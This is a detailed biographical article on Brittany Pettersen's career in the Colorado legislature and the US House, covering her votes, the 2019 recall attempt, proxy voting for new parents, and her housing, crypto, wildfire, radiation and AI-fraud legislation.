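# Brittany Pettersen: Career in the Colorado Legislature and the US House of Representatives

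## From youth organizing to the Colorado House and Senate, 2013 to 2022

Brittany Pettersen (born December 6, 1981) is a Democrat from Lakewood, a suburb west of Denver, who has represented Colorado's 7th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. Before that, she served in the Colorado House of Representatives from January 9, 2013, to January 4, 2019, and in the Colorado Senate from then until January 3, 2023.

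Pettersen has a degree in political science from Metropolitan State University of Denver. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, she was the first in her family to graduate from high school and college. Before running for office, she worked for New Era Colorado, a progressive nonprofit that organizes young voters.

Colorado's 65 state representatives serve two-year terms, and its 35 senators serve four-year terms. Pettersen won her first seat, House District 28 in the Lakewood area, with 52.71% of the vote in 2012 and kept it with 54.98% in 2014 and 55.58% in 2016. In 2018 she won Senate District 22, a strip of suburbs running north from Ken Caryl through Lakewood to Edgewater, with 58.16%. No Democrat ran against her in any of the four primaries. CPR News' *Two More Elected Dems Can Breathe Easy* (2019) counts her among five newly elected women who helped Democrats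 regain control of the Senate in 2018, though her own seat was already Democratic. Andy Kerr, also a Democrat, had held both of her seats before her.

### The 2013 death penalty vote

Pettersen's first widely reported vote went against most of her own party. In early 2013 two House Democrats, Claire Levy and Jovan Melton, sponsored House Bill 1264, which would have repealed the death penalty for future crimes and left existing sentences in place. The House Judiciary Committee rejected it on March 26, four votes to six. Colorado Politics' *Death penalty repeal killed* (2013) reports that Pettersen and Lois Court of Denver joined the committee's four Republicans in voting no, while another Democrat was absent for medical reasons. The bill would have cleared the committee six to four if both women had voted yes, but the vote would have tied if only one had.

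A week earlier, House Democrats had said they had the votes to pass repeal. Then Governor John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, voiced doubts at a lunch with the party's legislators and hinted at a veto. Court said she voted no because of the governor's reservations. Pettersen did not speak before the vote, according to the Associated Press' *Colorado Death Penalty Repeal Won't Move Forward*. Afterward she gave a different reason, saying that repeal "would not represent what my constituents want right now" and that she had not campaigned on it. She also denied that the governor's office had pressured legislators, and said they should discuss the question with voters in their districts. She had won her district four months earlier with less than 53% of the vote.

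### Laws on schools, addiction and savings

By 2017 Pettersen chaired the House Education Committee, and that spring she brokered a deal on one of the legislature's longest-running school disputes. Colorado school districts can ask local voters for extra property taxes, called mill levy overrides, on top of the money the state's funding formula provides. The overrides often pay for things like full-day kindergarten or teacher training. Charter schools, which are public schools that run with some independence from their district, had no guaranteed share of this money. Charter supporters called this discrimination, while opponents of a mandate thought locally elected school boards should decide how to spend local taxes. Senate Bill 61, which would have forced districts to share, had been stuck between the two chambers for months.

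Under Pettersen's compromise, a district had to either write and publish a plan for spending the extra money on its students' needs, whatever type of school they attended, or pass on 95% of the per-student amount to its charter and innovation schools. (Innovation schools are district schools with waivers from some rules.) The requirement began with the 2019–20 budget year. The compromise also made concessions to critics of charter schools. Charters had to post more tax documents and a list of their exemptions from state law, and they lost two automatic exemptions, one of which had let them skip competitive bidding for services.

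The deal nearly fell apart on May 8, in the last three days of the session. Chalkbeat's *After tensions mount, Colorado House advances charter school funding deal* (2017) recounts the day. Pettersen first attached the compromise to the annual school finance bill in her own committee. Senate Democrats objected, and Kerr argued that basic school funding should not get caught up in politics. House Democrats then copied the language into a separate bill, House Bill 1375, and a few of their own members held up the proceedings until the House agreed to deal with school funding first. Late that night the House removed the compromise from the finance bill and gave both measures initial approval. Pettersen called the deal "a compromise most people thought was impossible."

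The House voted 46–19 for the bill on May 9, and the Senate voted 31–4 for it on May 10, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Distributing Mill Levy Override Revenue To Schools* (2017). The Senate's margin suggests that most Democrats there had objected more to how the policy was packaged than to the policy itself. Hickenlooper signed the bill on June 2. Two years later, some legislators tried to reverse part of it. Fish (2019) reported that all but one of the Democrats on the House Education Committee joined Republicans to defeat that attempt, which preserved an expected $10.5 million for charter schools in the following school year.

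Addiction treatment became her main issue the same year. In April, she asked the legislature's leaders to set up an interim committee on opioid and other substance use disorders (Pettersen, 2017, *Legislative Request for Interim Study Committee*). Interim committees meet between sessions, hear from experts and draft bills for the next session. Pettersen told The Durango Herald that she made the request after seeing her mother struggle with addiction for decades and then beg for help that the system could not provide. She became the committee's chair, with Republican senator Kent Lambert as vice chair. She still chaired it after moving to the Senate, and said in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats that she had led it for three years.

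The committee's first round of work produced six bills for the 2018 session, and five passed. One of them, House Bill 1136, added residential and inpatient addiction treatment and medically supervised detoxification to Colorado's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before the benefit could start, the state had to obtain federal approval so that the federal government would share the cost. Patients also had to meet recognized clinical criteria for that level of care. For the first year, the legislature set aside only $236,827, to prepare the program.

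That small figure seems to have helped. The Colorado Health Institute's *Waiting for 2019*, a review of the session, ranks the bill as the most surprising success of the opioid package and credits Pettersen with persuading colleagues to focus on the manageable cost of developing the program. The Colorado General Assembly's *Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2018) records votes of 8–3 in the bill's first House committee, 49–12 in the full House, 34–0 in the Senate, and 52–13 when the House approved the amended version. Hickenlooper signed it on June 5. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2017 and 2018, so both this law and the charter school law needed Republican votes.

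Her work on household finances took longer and split the legislature more sharply. In 2017 she and Representative Buckner sponsored a House bill, *Concerning the Creation of the Colorado Secure Savings Plan* (2017). It would have automatically enrolled private-sector workers in individual retirement accounts funded by payroll deductions, and required employers above a certain size to take part. The bill did not become law. In 2019, by then a senator, Pettersen helped pass a more modest measure that created a board in the state treasurer's office to study the problem. The board compared three approaches and recommended automatic enrollment, more or less the 2017 plan.

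Senate Bill 20-200, which Pettersen sponsored with Senator Kerry Donovan, directed the board to build the program. Plural Policy's *Implementation Of CO Colorado Secure Savings Program* (2020) traces the bill's history. The board had to write rules on enrollment, withdrawals and exemptions for employers, and the legislature moved about $1.2 million to the treasury to start the work. The Senate passed the bill on June 6, 2020. The House passed it 41–24 six days later, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *Secure Savings Passes the House!* (2020). Democrats held 41 seats in that chamber and Republicans held 24. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on July 14.

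These laws are a small part of her output. Colorado Capitol Watch, a bill-tracking service, lists her as a main sponsor of 26 bills from 2019 alone, at least 21 of which became law. They include the Equal Pay for Equal Work Act, four measures on substance use, and the state's "red flag" gun law. Lois Court, who had voted with her on the death penalty six years earlier, sponsored the gun law with her in the Senate.

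The Colorado General Assembly's *Brittany Pettersen* lists another 20 bills for 2022, her final session. One changed the criminal penalties for synthetic opiates and tied treatment at sentencing to an assessment of the defendant's drug use. Another let legislators miss part of a session without losing pay, and she later took up a similar issue in Congress.

### The 2019 recall attempt

Colorado voters can recall state officials before their terms end, even for purely political reasons. Recalls were rare until 2013, when voters ousted two Democratic senators over gun legislation. After the 2018 election gave Democrats the governorship and both chambers, opponents on the right started six recall campaigns within months. One was against Pettersen, who had been a senator since January 2019. Nancy Pallozzi, a Lakewood Republican who had lost to Pettersen in the 2016 House race, led the campaign.

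Our Colorado Way of Life, a committee that opposed recalls of Democratic legislators, began buying Facebook advertisements for Pettersen in mid-June, before there was a petition to recall her. On June 30 it held an event in Lakewood with the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the local congressman, Ed Perlmutter. By early July the committee had raised more than $127,000, according to Colorado Politics' *First petition to seek recall of Gov. Jared Polis approved* (2019), though much of its spending had gone to defend another legislator. Nobody had yet formed a committee to finance the campaign against Pettersen.

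On July 12 the secretary of state's office approved the petition, along with one against Senator Pete Lee of Colorado Springs. If both had succeeded, Democrats would have lost their two-vote majority in the Senate. Three days later Pallozzi's side withdrew its petition because it wrongly accused Pettersen of voting for a school vaccine bill. The Senate never voted on that bill, according to Carliner's *Recently approved recall petition against Colorado Senator Pettersen withdrawn*. The organizers corrected the text and filed again. They then had until September 16 to collect 18,376 valid signatures, about a quarter of the votes cast for the seat in 2018.

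The corrected petition accused her of supporting taxpayer-funded heroin injection sites and four laws from the 2019 session. Ballotpedia's *Recall efforts against two Colorado state senators end with no signatures submitted* (2019) explains what each law did:

- The red flag law lets a judge temporarily take firearms from a person who poses a threat to themselves or others.
- The oil and gas law gave local governments more control over the industry and told the state to put safety ahead of promoting production.
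- The national popular vote law would award Colorado's presidential electors to the winner of the nationwide vote. It takes effect only if enough other states join.
- The sex education law updated the curriculum for districts that teach the subject, adding material on consent and sexual orientation, among other things.

Pettersen was a main sponsor of only the first. The injection-site charge was the organizers' chief complaint, but it had the least connection to her work as a senator, since nobody introduced such a bill in 2019. It did have a basis in her earlier work on the opioid committee, whose bills included Senate Bill 40. According to a summary from the ACLU of Colorado, that bill would have created a pilot site in Denver where people could inject drugs under supervision. It died in February 2018, while Pettersen was still in the House.

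Her side mostly answered by attacking the recall itself. "I'm proud of my record. This is an unfortunate abuse of power," she told The Colorado Sun (2019), adding that regular elections exist for people who disagree with a legislator. Morgan Carroll, who chaired the state Democratic Party, called the recalls "sore-loser politics." Curtis Hubbard, a spokesman for the anti-recall group Democracy First Colorado, said the organizers had designed the recalls to raise money and collect data on voters in competitive districts. None of them argued the merits of the four laws in these replies.

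On September 10, six days before the deadline, the organizers told the secretary of state's office that they would not hand in signatures against either senator. They described the campaigns as suspended and said they were "confident in the success of our future efforts." Pettersen said she had known her constituents "wouldn't fall for this scam." The Colorado Sun (2019) pointed out that withholding the petitions had advantages for the organizers, since signers could sign again in a later recall and their names stayed private. It also means there is no official signature count to show how close the campaign came.

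### The 2017 campaign for Congress

Perlmutter, who had come to Lakewood to help Pettersen fight the recall, held the seat in Congress that she had tried to win two years earlier. On April 9, 2017, he announced that he would run for governor. Pettersen entered the race for his 7th district seat half an hour later. Three other Democrats ran: Kerr, state senator Dominick Moreno, and Dan Baer, who presented himself as an outsider.

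The opening lasted about four months. In July Perlmutter dropped out of the governor's race, according to Denverite's *Rep. Ed Perlmutter says he lacks “the fire in the belly”* (2017), and on August 21 he decided to run for re-election. Pettersen and Moreno suspended their campaigns and endorsed him that day, according to Colorado Pols' *Perlmutter Will Run for Re-Election in CD-7* (2017). Kerr followed the next morning. Pettersen had entered the race because the seat was open, and staying in would have meant running against a sitting congressman from her own party.

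Pettersen announced her campaign for Kerr's state Senate seat on September 13, according to Colorado Politics' *State Rep. Brittany Pettersen to run for Colorado Senate* (2017). Perlmutter stayed in Congress until he retired, and Pettersen won his seat in 2022.

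## Election to Congress and her roles in the House

Colorado's 7th congressional district covers Denver's western suburbs, including Lakewood, Arvada, Golden and Broomfield. It also covers rural central Colorado, including Park, Lake, Chaffee, Fremont and Custer counties. About 724,000 people live in the district, most of them in Jefferson and Broomfield counties.

The district was created after the 2000 census and was at first evenly split between the parties. A Republican won its first race, in 2002, by 121 votes. Perlmutter won the seat for the Democrats in 2006 and was reelected seven times as the suburbs became more Democratic. Redistricting after the 2020 census added the rural counties but left the district leaning Democratic. The Cook Political Report rates it D+8, meaning that its presidential vote is about eight points more Democratic than the nation's.

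### Three elections

In January 2022 Perlmutter announced that he would retire at the end of his term. Pettersen declared her candidacy on January 11, and this time the seat stayed open. No other Democrat ran in the primary.

Her Republican opponent that November was Erik Aadland, an Army veteran. She won with 204,984 votes, or 56.38%, to his 41.4%, and two minor-party candidates took most of the rest. Other Democrats did about as well in the district. US senator Michael Bennet won 57% there and Attorney General Weiser 56%, while Governor Polis did better, with 60%.

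On July 12, 2024, while running for a second term, Pettersen called on President Joe Biden to withdraw from the presidential race, about two weeks after his poor debate against Donald Trump. By then, about 20 of the more than 200 House Democrats had done so. Biden withdrew nine days later, and Vice President Kamala Harris replaced him on the ticket.

Harris won the district by 56% to 41%. Pettersen did almost the same, beating the Republican, Sergei Matveyuk, by 55.33% to 41.15%. Her share was roughly a percentage point lower than in 2022, but she received about 30,000 more votes because turnout is higher in presidential years.

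Pettersen won her third House election in November 2026 with 60.71% of the vote against Republican Tim Bennett, 5.4 points more than in 2024 with the same district boundaries. Bennett had criticized both parties, while Pettersen kept her campaign focused on Trump. She received slightly fewer votes than in 2024 (230,042), but total turnout fell by more.

Democrats generally did well that year and won control of the US House in the same election. Voters in the district had shown signs of enthusiasm by June, when 113,707 people voted for Pettersen in her uncontested primary, compared with 71,497 in 2022. Weiser and Bennet's contest for the nomination for governor, on the same ballot, probably brought out many of those voters. It is hard to say how much of her gain in November was due to her rather than her party.

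### The Financial Services Committee

Pettersen has served on the Financial Services Committee since her first term. Her office's *Committees and Caucuses* lists banking, insurance, real estate, public and assisted housing, and securities as subjects the committee covers. Bills on these subjects normally go to the committee before the full House considers them.

Members do much of their work in hearings and markups. At a hearing, they take turns questioning witnesses, such as regulators or bank executives, usually for five minutes each. At a markup, they propose and vote on amendments to a bill, then vote on whether to send it to the full House. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills get a markup, and most bills never get one.

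Republicans controlled the House in the 118th and 119th Congresses, so Pettersen has always been in the minority on the committee. She could question any witness and make the committee vote on an amendment, but she could not schedule a hearing or a markup. Her bills needed Republican support to advance, much as her opioid treatment bill had in Colorado's divided legislature.

Each member also sits on subcommittees, which hold hearings on narrower subjects. In the 118th Congress Pettersen's were:

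- National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions, which deals with matters like money laundering and sanctions
- Housing and Insurance

In the 119th Congress, Pettersen kept her seat on the Housing and Insurance Subcommittee and exchanged her other subcommittee seat for one on Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and Artificial Intelligence. Both subcommittees cover areas in which she has legislated. Three of her housing bills became part of a law that took effect in July 2026, and in 2024 she served on both the House AI Task Force and the committee's AI working group.

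She also belongs to several caucuses, voluntary groups of members with a shared interest and no formal power over bills. They include Future Forum, a group of younger House Democrats; the New Democrat Coalition, which represents the party's center; the Congressional Equality Caucus, which works on LGBTQ rights; and the YIMBY Caucus, which wants to make it easier to build housing. ("YIMBY" stands for "yes in my backyard.")

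### Proxy voting for new parents

Pettersen's best-known campaign in Congress is to allow proxy voting for members who have just given birth. House members must be in the chamber to vote, and the rules make no exception for childbirth. The House allowed proxy voting during the COVID-19 pandemic, starting in May 2020, but Republicans ended it when they took control in January 2023.

Pettersen had her first son in January 2020, during a session of the Colorado Senate, and her second in late January 2025, at the start of her second term in Congress. She worked with Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who had given birth in 2023 while in office, on a measure to let new parents vote by proxy for up to 12 weeks. The measure would cover members who gave birth and those whose spouses did.

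On February 25, 2025, about a month after giving birth, Pettersen flew to Washington with her son and held him on the House floor while she voted against the Republicans' budget resolution. It passed 217–215, a margin so small that each absence mattered to both parties.

Speaker Mike Johnson opposed the proxy measure and would not bring it to a vote. Luna tried to get around him with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a stalled measure if 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign it. She and Pettersen got the signatures in March. Republican leaders then tried to block the petition by adding language to a procedural rule for other bills. On April 1, Pettersen was again on the floor with her son when nine Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat that rule, 222–206. Johnson canceled the rest of the week's votes.

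Johnson's main objection to proxy voting was that it violated the Constitution, which requires a quorum, a majority of members, for the House to do business. He argued that those members must be physically present. The courts have not settled this question. House Republicans sued over the pandemic proxy voting rule, but federal courts dismissed the case, ruling that judges could not review the House's internal voting rules, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022.

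He also warned that an exception for new parents would lead to others. This seems to me the harder objection to dismiss, since a member having chemotherapy or caring for a dying spouse has a similar claim. Opponents could also point to the pandemic rule, which members of both parties had used for absences that had little to do with the virus. Luna and Pettersen's measure was much narrower, with a fixed time limit and an event that is easy to verify, but a later House could still widen it.

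Within days Luna accepted a compromise with Johnson to revive an old House practice called vote pairing. An absent member pairs with a colleague who plans to vote the other way, and that colleague votes "present" instead of yes or no. Each side loses one vote, so the margin stays the same. If Pettersen had stayed home in February and paired with a Republican, the budget resolution would have passed 216–214 instead of 217–215.

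Pettersen rejected the deal as "not a workable solution." Proxy voting lets a trusted colleague cast an absent member's vote, but pairing requires an opponent to give up their own vote, which the opponent's party has a strong reason to refuse when the vote is close. In April, Republicans put the pairing language into another procedural rule, which ended the attempt to force a vote on proxy voting.

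She tried again in September 2026, when the House Rules Committee took members' suggestions for the next Congress. Jim McGovern, the committee's senior Democrat, said his party would include the proposal in its rules package if it won the House. The House adopts its rules by majority vote at the start of each Congress, so a nearly united Democratic majority could adopt the proposal in January 2027 without a discharge petition.

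### The missed vote on Pete Hegseth

A week after her third election win, Pettersen missed a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, although she had supported impeachment for months. In April 2026, she and seven other Democrats co-sponsored a resolution by Yassamin Ansari of Arizona with six articles of impeachment. The resolution focused on US operations in Iran, "Signalgate" and alleged personal misconduct, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

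Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the November resolution. Its eight articles included charges that Hegseth had violated the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits military action without Congress's approval, and had ordered unlawful killings in attacks on alleged drug boats. Hegseth said the operations were lawful. On November 10 Republicans moved to refer the resolution to the Judiciary Committee, where it would expire with the 119th Congress on January 3. A yes vote was therefore a vote to stop the impeachment.

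The motion passed, 211–204. *Full List of Democrats who missed hegseth impeachment vote* (Radcliffe, 2026) reported that it had failed, but the official record, *Roll Call 317* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists it as passed, as do later reports, including *Democrat's excuse for missing Hegseth impeachment vote under scrutiny* (McFall, 2026) in the same magazine.

Pettersen was one of 11 Democrats who did not vote. Seven Republicans were also absent, and Massie was the only Republican to vote no, according to EconoTimes' *18 House Members Did Not Vote* (2026). Pettersen wrote on social media that she had been "denied the ability to vote," and said the vote had closed early, before she could take part.

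The timing does not support the claim that the vote closed early. The House had scheduled 15 minutes for the vote and kept it open for 29, according to ABC News' *Several Democrats missed the crucial Hegseth impeachment vote. Many blamed traffic* (2026). Another count is 27 minutes. Either way, members had nearly twice the scheduled time, and they had known for at least 18 hours that votes would begin at 5:30 p.m.

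There is better evidence that something delayed Pettersen. Several of the absent Democrats blamed a traffic incident and a police escort near the Capitol, and the chief of staff to Marilyn Strickland of Washington said the delay made Strickland miss the vote by one minute. Pettersen, Strickland and four others had reached the chamber by the next vote. But Pettersen's post did not mention traffic, and the Capitol Police had not confirmed the incident when ABC News published its account.

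Her vote alone would not have changed the outcome. If all six latecomers had voted no, the motion would still have passed 211–210. If all 11 absent Democrats had voted no, it would have failed 215–211, which is why the absences angered other Democrats. Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California said there was "no reason why we should have lost this vote because of attendance issues." But if the seven absent Republicans had also been present, and every member except Massie had voted with their party, the motion would have passed 218–215.

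### Her position in December 2026

Pettersen remains on the Financial Services Committee and its two subcommittees until the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Her third term begins that day, and she will be in the House majority for the first time. Democrats chose their leaders for the new Congress in November, according to KSL's *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026). Pettersen does not appear to have received a new leadership or committee post by early December, but parties often settle committee seats only around the start of a new Congress.

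## Legislation on housing, finance and disaster relief

Three of Pettersen's housing bills became law in July 2026 as parts of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a 59-section law meant to make housing cheaper and easier to build. This is her clearest legislative result in Congress. She was the lead sponsor of only one, the VALID Act. Republicans sponsored the other two and she joined both from the start, which was sensible because Republicans decided which bills advanced in the House. She introduced her main bills on wildfires and radiation in the summer of 2026, when little of the term was left.

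### Zoning and rural housing

Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican who chairs the Housing and Insurance Subcommittee, introduced the *Housing Supply Frameworks Act* in April 2025, with Pettersen as his only original co-sponsor. It deals with zoning, the state and local rules on what owners may build on their land. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) must now work with an outside task force to publish guidelines and best practices for these rules, and later report which states and localities have adopted them. The guidelines, which local governments can ignore, replace a HUD clearinghouse on regulatory barriers to housing.

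Marlin Stutzman, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Streamlining Rural Housing Act of 2025*, with Pettersen, Republican Lisa McClain and Democrat David Scott as original co-sponsors. Rural projects funded by both HUD and the Department of Agriculture had to go through separate environmental reviews and inspections for each department, according to *The Streamlining Rural Housing Act, Introduced by Rep. Stutzman, Passes House* (Office of Rep. Marlin Stutzman, 2026).

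The new law requires the two departments to sign an agreement to reconsider their environmental review process and look into joint inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644* (2026). It does not abolish the second review, and the departments could meet these requirements while changing very little.

Pettersen and Flood's fourth bill, the Identifying Regulatory Barriers to Housing Supply Act, pushed communities to streamline local building rules and plan more openly. It passed the House in February 2026 with the rest of the package, according to her office's *Rep. Pettersen's Bipartisan Housing Bills Pass House*. The House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026) lists no section of the final law under that name.

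### How the VALID Act became law

The VALID Act aims to inform veterans that they can get a cheaper mortgage. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees home loans for eligible service members and veterans, often with no down payment. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which is part of HUD, insures mortgages for a wider group of buyers. Lenders already had to show FHA applicants how an FHA loan compared with a conventional one, but they did not have to mention VA loans.

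Pettersen introduced the *VA Loan Informed Disclosure Act of 2025* on June 3, 2025, with Republicans Harriet Hageman and Young Kim and Democrat Nikema Williams. The bill added VA loans to the comparison, without making lenders work out whether an applicant was eligible for one. It also put a question about military service above the signature line on the standard mortgage application, so that lenders would know early to bring up VA loans.

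Only 10% to 15% of eligible veterans use the loans, according to the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Pettersen, Van Hollen, Boozman, Hageman, Williams, Kim Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2025). Pettersen argued that no veteran should miss out "simply because they didn't know it was an option." The figure probably overstates the problem, since some eligible veterans rent, own their homes outright or have good reasons to choose another loan. But adding a column to an existing form would take little effort, so the change could be worthwhile even if it helps only a small share of eligible veterans.

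The bill never passed on its own. Its two parts moved in and out of larger housing bills for about a year:

- **August 2025:** The Senate Banking Committee sent the full Senate a housing bill that included the VALID Act. In October the Senate added a modified version of that housing bill to the annual defense bill, but the final defense law left it out.
- **February 9, 2026:** The House passed its own housing bill. In committee, Pettersen had added an amendment that covered only the military service question.
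- **March 12:** The Senate replaced the House's text with its own, which had both the question and the loan comparison.
- **May 20:** The House passed another version, which kept the question but dropped the comparison.
- **June 22 and 23:** The Senate and then the House approved a compromise with both parts. Applicants can also answer the service question with "Prefer Not to Answer."

In early June, while the House and Senate were still exchanging versions of the legislation, Pettersen recalled a warning from her first year in the Colorado legislature. Frank McNulty, a former speaker of the state House, had told new members that "the enemy is not the Republicans or the Democrats, it's the Senate," according to KUNC's *Housing policy tug of war resumes in Congress* (2026). But the Senate sided with her on the VALID Act, keeping the loan comparison that the House dropped. The Senate's March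 version left out the zoning bill, which the House restored.

### A law without a signature

The final votes were 85–5 in the Senate and 358–32 in the House. President Trump at first supported the bill, but the day after the House vote he canceled the signing and said he would not hold it until Congress passed the SAVE America Act, which would require people to show a birth certificate or passport when registering to vote. Pettersen called this "absolutely reckless" in Denver7's *Colorado lawmaker says president is holding housing affordability bill hostage* and said Democrats would not trade voting rights for the housing bill.

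Trump had little leverage over the bill. If he neither signed nor vetoed it, it would become law after ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress had not adjourned. He could have vetoed it, but both chambers had passed it with far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Congress sent him the bill on June 29, and it became law on July 11.

Pettersen also claims credit for a change that was not in any of her three bills. The law limits large investors' purchases of single-family homes. Her office says she helped revise a provision that would have blocked build-to-rent projects, in which developers build houses to rent them out (*Rep. Pettersen Delivers Major Housing Affordability Wins for Colorado Families*). Denver7 also describes her as a key negotiator, but that description leaves it unclear how much of the change was her doing.

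Her three bills are modest compared with Colorado's housing shortage, which the state demographer puts at 106,000 homes. They produce guidance, an agreement between departments and a better disclosure form. Other parts of the law, such as new grants and looser environmental rules, are more likely to affect how many homes developers build.

### Digital assets

Pettersen's record on cryptocurrency is more mixed. The House passed two major cryptocurrency bills on July 17, 2025. One, the GENIUS Act, set federal rules for payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer must redeem for a fixed value. It limits issuers mainly to bank subsidiaries and companies with federal or state approval (Office of Rep. Cloud, *GENIUS Act*, 2025). Trump signed it that month.

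The CLARITY Act covers the wider crypto market and would divide oversight between federal securities and commodities regulators. It had cleared the Senate Banking Committee but was still awaiting a full Senate vote in early June 2026, according to Yellowhammer News' *Katie Britt votes to advance Clarity Act in Banking Committee*.

In July 2023, Pettersen voted in the Financial Services Committee for an earlier bill on the same subject as CLARITY, and the committee advanced the earlier bill 35–15. On June 10, 2025, she voted against CLARITY in the same committee, which approved it 32–19. Stand With Crypto, an industry advocacy group, labels the first vote "very pro-crypto" and the second "very anti-crypto" in its *Key Vote Alert*, and gives her a B overall. These committee votes do not show how she voted on either bill on the House floor.

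It is unclear why she changed sides, but one possible reason is Trump's crypto business, which became a major concern for Democrats between the two votes. Jim Himes of Connecticut voted for GENIUS because he thought some regulation of stablecoins was better than none. He voted against CLARITY, saying it would let Trump keep profiting from crypto while in office (Office of Rep. Jim Himes, 2025).

Other Democrats disagreed with him. Nikki Budzinski of Illinois voted for both bills and said she had helped get strong consumer protections into CLARITY (*Congresswoman Budzinski Statement on Vote to Regulate Digital Assets and Protect Consumers* (2025)). Laura Friedman of California voted against both. According to her office's *Friedman Statement on the CLARITY and GENIUS Act* (2025), Republicans had rejected amendments she supported to bar the president and members of Congress from crypto conflicts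 of interest, set capital standards for stablecoin issuers and crack down on scams at crypto ATMs.

Blocking the bills would not have stopped Trump from selling crypto, and it would have left customers without the new protections. But federal rules also make a market look safer, which could bring in more buyers and make his business more valuable. Democrats had a better reason to vote no if they expected another chance to pass a stricter bill.

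### The 2026 wildfire package

In the summer of 2026, the Aspen Acres and Willow fires burned in Custer and Lake counties, in Pettersen's district. Fires across Colorado that summer burned over 100,000 acres and more than 300 homes, and four wildland firefighters died. Pettersen responded with six bills. Her office's *In Response to the Aspen Acres and Willow Fires, Rep. Pettersen Leads* describes them.

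Pettersen's most ambitious disaster relief bill is the Guaranteed Disaster Assistance Act. After a disaster, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can give states hazard mitigation grants for work that reduces damage from future disasters, such as clearing brush around a town. These grants can depend on the president declaring a major disaster, which the Trump administration refused to do for Colorado's Lee and Elk fires of 2025. Under the bill, a state would also get hazard mitigation money automatically whenever FEMA approved a fire management grant, which separately helps pay for fighting a dangerous fire.

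FEMA already has a program that can award mitigation grants in this situation, but it does not have to use it. In Office of Sen. Heinrich's *Letter to FEMA regarding wildfire disasters, FMAGs and HMGP*, senators complained that many states got nothing from the program after qualifying fires in 2025 and 2026. Pettersen's bill would therefore mainly take away the administration's discretion. That would protect states from political favoritism but also commit federal money to fires that a state could have recovered from on its own.

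Pettersen has no co-lead on this bill. The other five have one each:

- **Wildfire Research Coordination Act**, with Republican Mike Lawler of New York: makes a Defense Department research program coordinate its fire research priorities with an Interior Department program.
- **Wildfire Responder Protection Act**, also with Lawler: expands the definition of "firefighter" so that more workers, such as prescribed fire crews, get health coverage for hazards on the job.
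- **HUD Disaster Information Improvements Act**, with Republican Tim Moore of North Carolina: makes HUD coordinate with FEMA and the Small Business Administration on aid to families and businesses.
- **Emergency Mountain Pine Beetle Response Act**, with Colorado Democrat Joe Neguse: creates grants to fight the beetles, which kill pines and leave more fuel for fires.
- **Mountain Pine Beetle Coordination Act**, also with Neguse: directs the Forest Service to make agreements with states to prevent and monitor outbreaks.

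Pettersen thought the administration might not want to give up its power over disaster money, but that the bills on data sharing and coordination could win support from both parties, according to KUNC's *Colorado Rep. Brittany Pettersen introduces package of wildfire bills* (2026). An earlier bill of hers, the Post-Disaster Reforestation and Restoration Act, had already passed the House. Any of these bills that Congress does not enact by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and she would have to reintroduce them.

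### Compensation for radiation exposure

Pettersen's district also has two sites left over from the nuclear weapons industry. The Rocky Flats Plant, northwest of Denver, made plutonium parts for bombs, and the Cotter mill near Cañon City processed uranium ore. Around the start of September 2026 she announced a bill with James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, that would compensate more people who lived near such sites.

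The bill builds on the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which pays people who developed certain illnesses after exposure to nuclear testing or uranium work. Congress let the program lapse in 2024, then revived and expanded it in 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending law. Moylan said the 2025 version left out many affected groups (Drew, 2026, *Federal lawmakers to introduce bill reauthorizing, expanding RECA*).

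Pettersen's office explains in *Congresswoman Pettersen Continues Fight to Support Those Impacted by Radiation* that the new bill would add 57 ZIP codes around Rocky Flats and the Cotter mill to the part of the program that covers nuclear waste. It would also cover "downwinders," people exposed to fallout from nuclear tests, if they lived anywhere in Colorado for at least a year between 1951 and 1992. Claimants would still need a qualifying illness, but the bill would lengthen the list of diseases. They could also use sworn statements when records no longer exist, which would help people prove where they lived 60 years ago.

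Covering a whole state is simple to administer, but it treats someone who lived there for a year the same as someone who spent decades under heavier fallout. Statewide coverage would also cost more, which could be an obstacle. An earlier expansion passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House. The current program expires in 2028, so Congress will have to decide during Pettersen's third term whether to renew it, even if this bill lapses in January.

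## Work on artificial intelligence and financial fraud

Pettersen's work on artificial intelligence is mostly about bank fraud. Her main bill on the subject, the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, would require federal financial regulators to study how criminals use AI against banks and their customers. (A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to imitate a real person.) She has introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, but it has not left committee. She has been less specific about state AI laws, although in 2025 she asked Colorado's legislature to delay one.

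### Two AI panels in 2024

Pettersen sat on two AI panels in 2024, which some biographies confuse. In January, the Financial Services Committee's chair, Patrick McHenry, and its senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, set up the committee's 12-member AI working group, which dealt only with finance and housing. Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the 24-member House AI Task Force, which covered every policy area, on February 20. Only Pettersen and French Hill, an Arkansas Republican who now chairs the committee, served on both.

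The working group held six roundtables. At the first two, regulators told members that companies using AI still had to obey anti-discrimination laws. Companies and consumer advocates joined the other four. Many capital markets firms said they had used machine learning for ten years or more. Housing and insurance businesses were using AI to screen tenants and to decide on mortgages and policies. A session on national security covered how criminals use AI to get past banks' defenses and how banks use it to respond.

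Committee staff published their conclusions in July. They wanted the committee to make sure that regulators enforced existing laws, looked for gaps in them and had the right tools to oversee new products. The House Financial Services Committee's *AI Innovation Explored* (2024), a memo for a hearing that month, lists six takeaways, none of which proposes a specific new rule for AI in finance.

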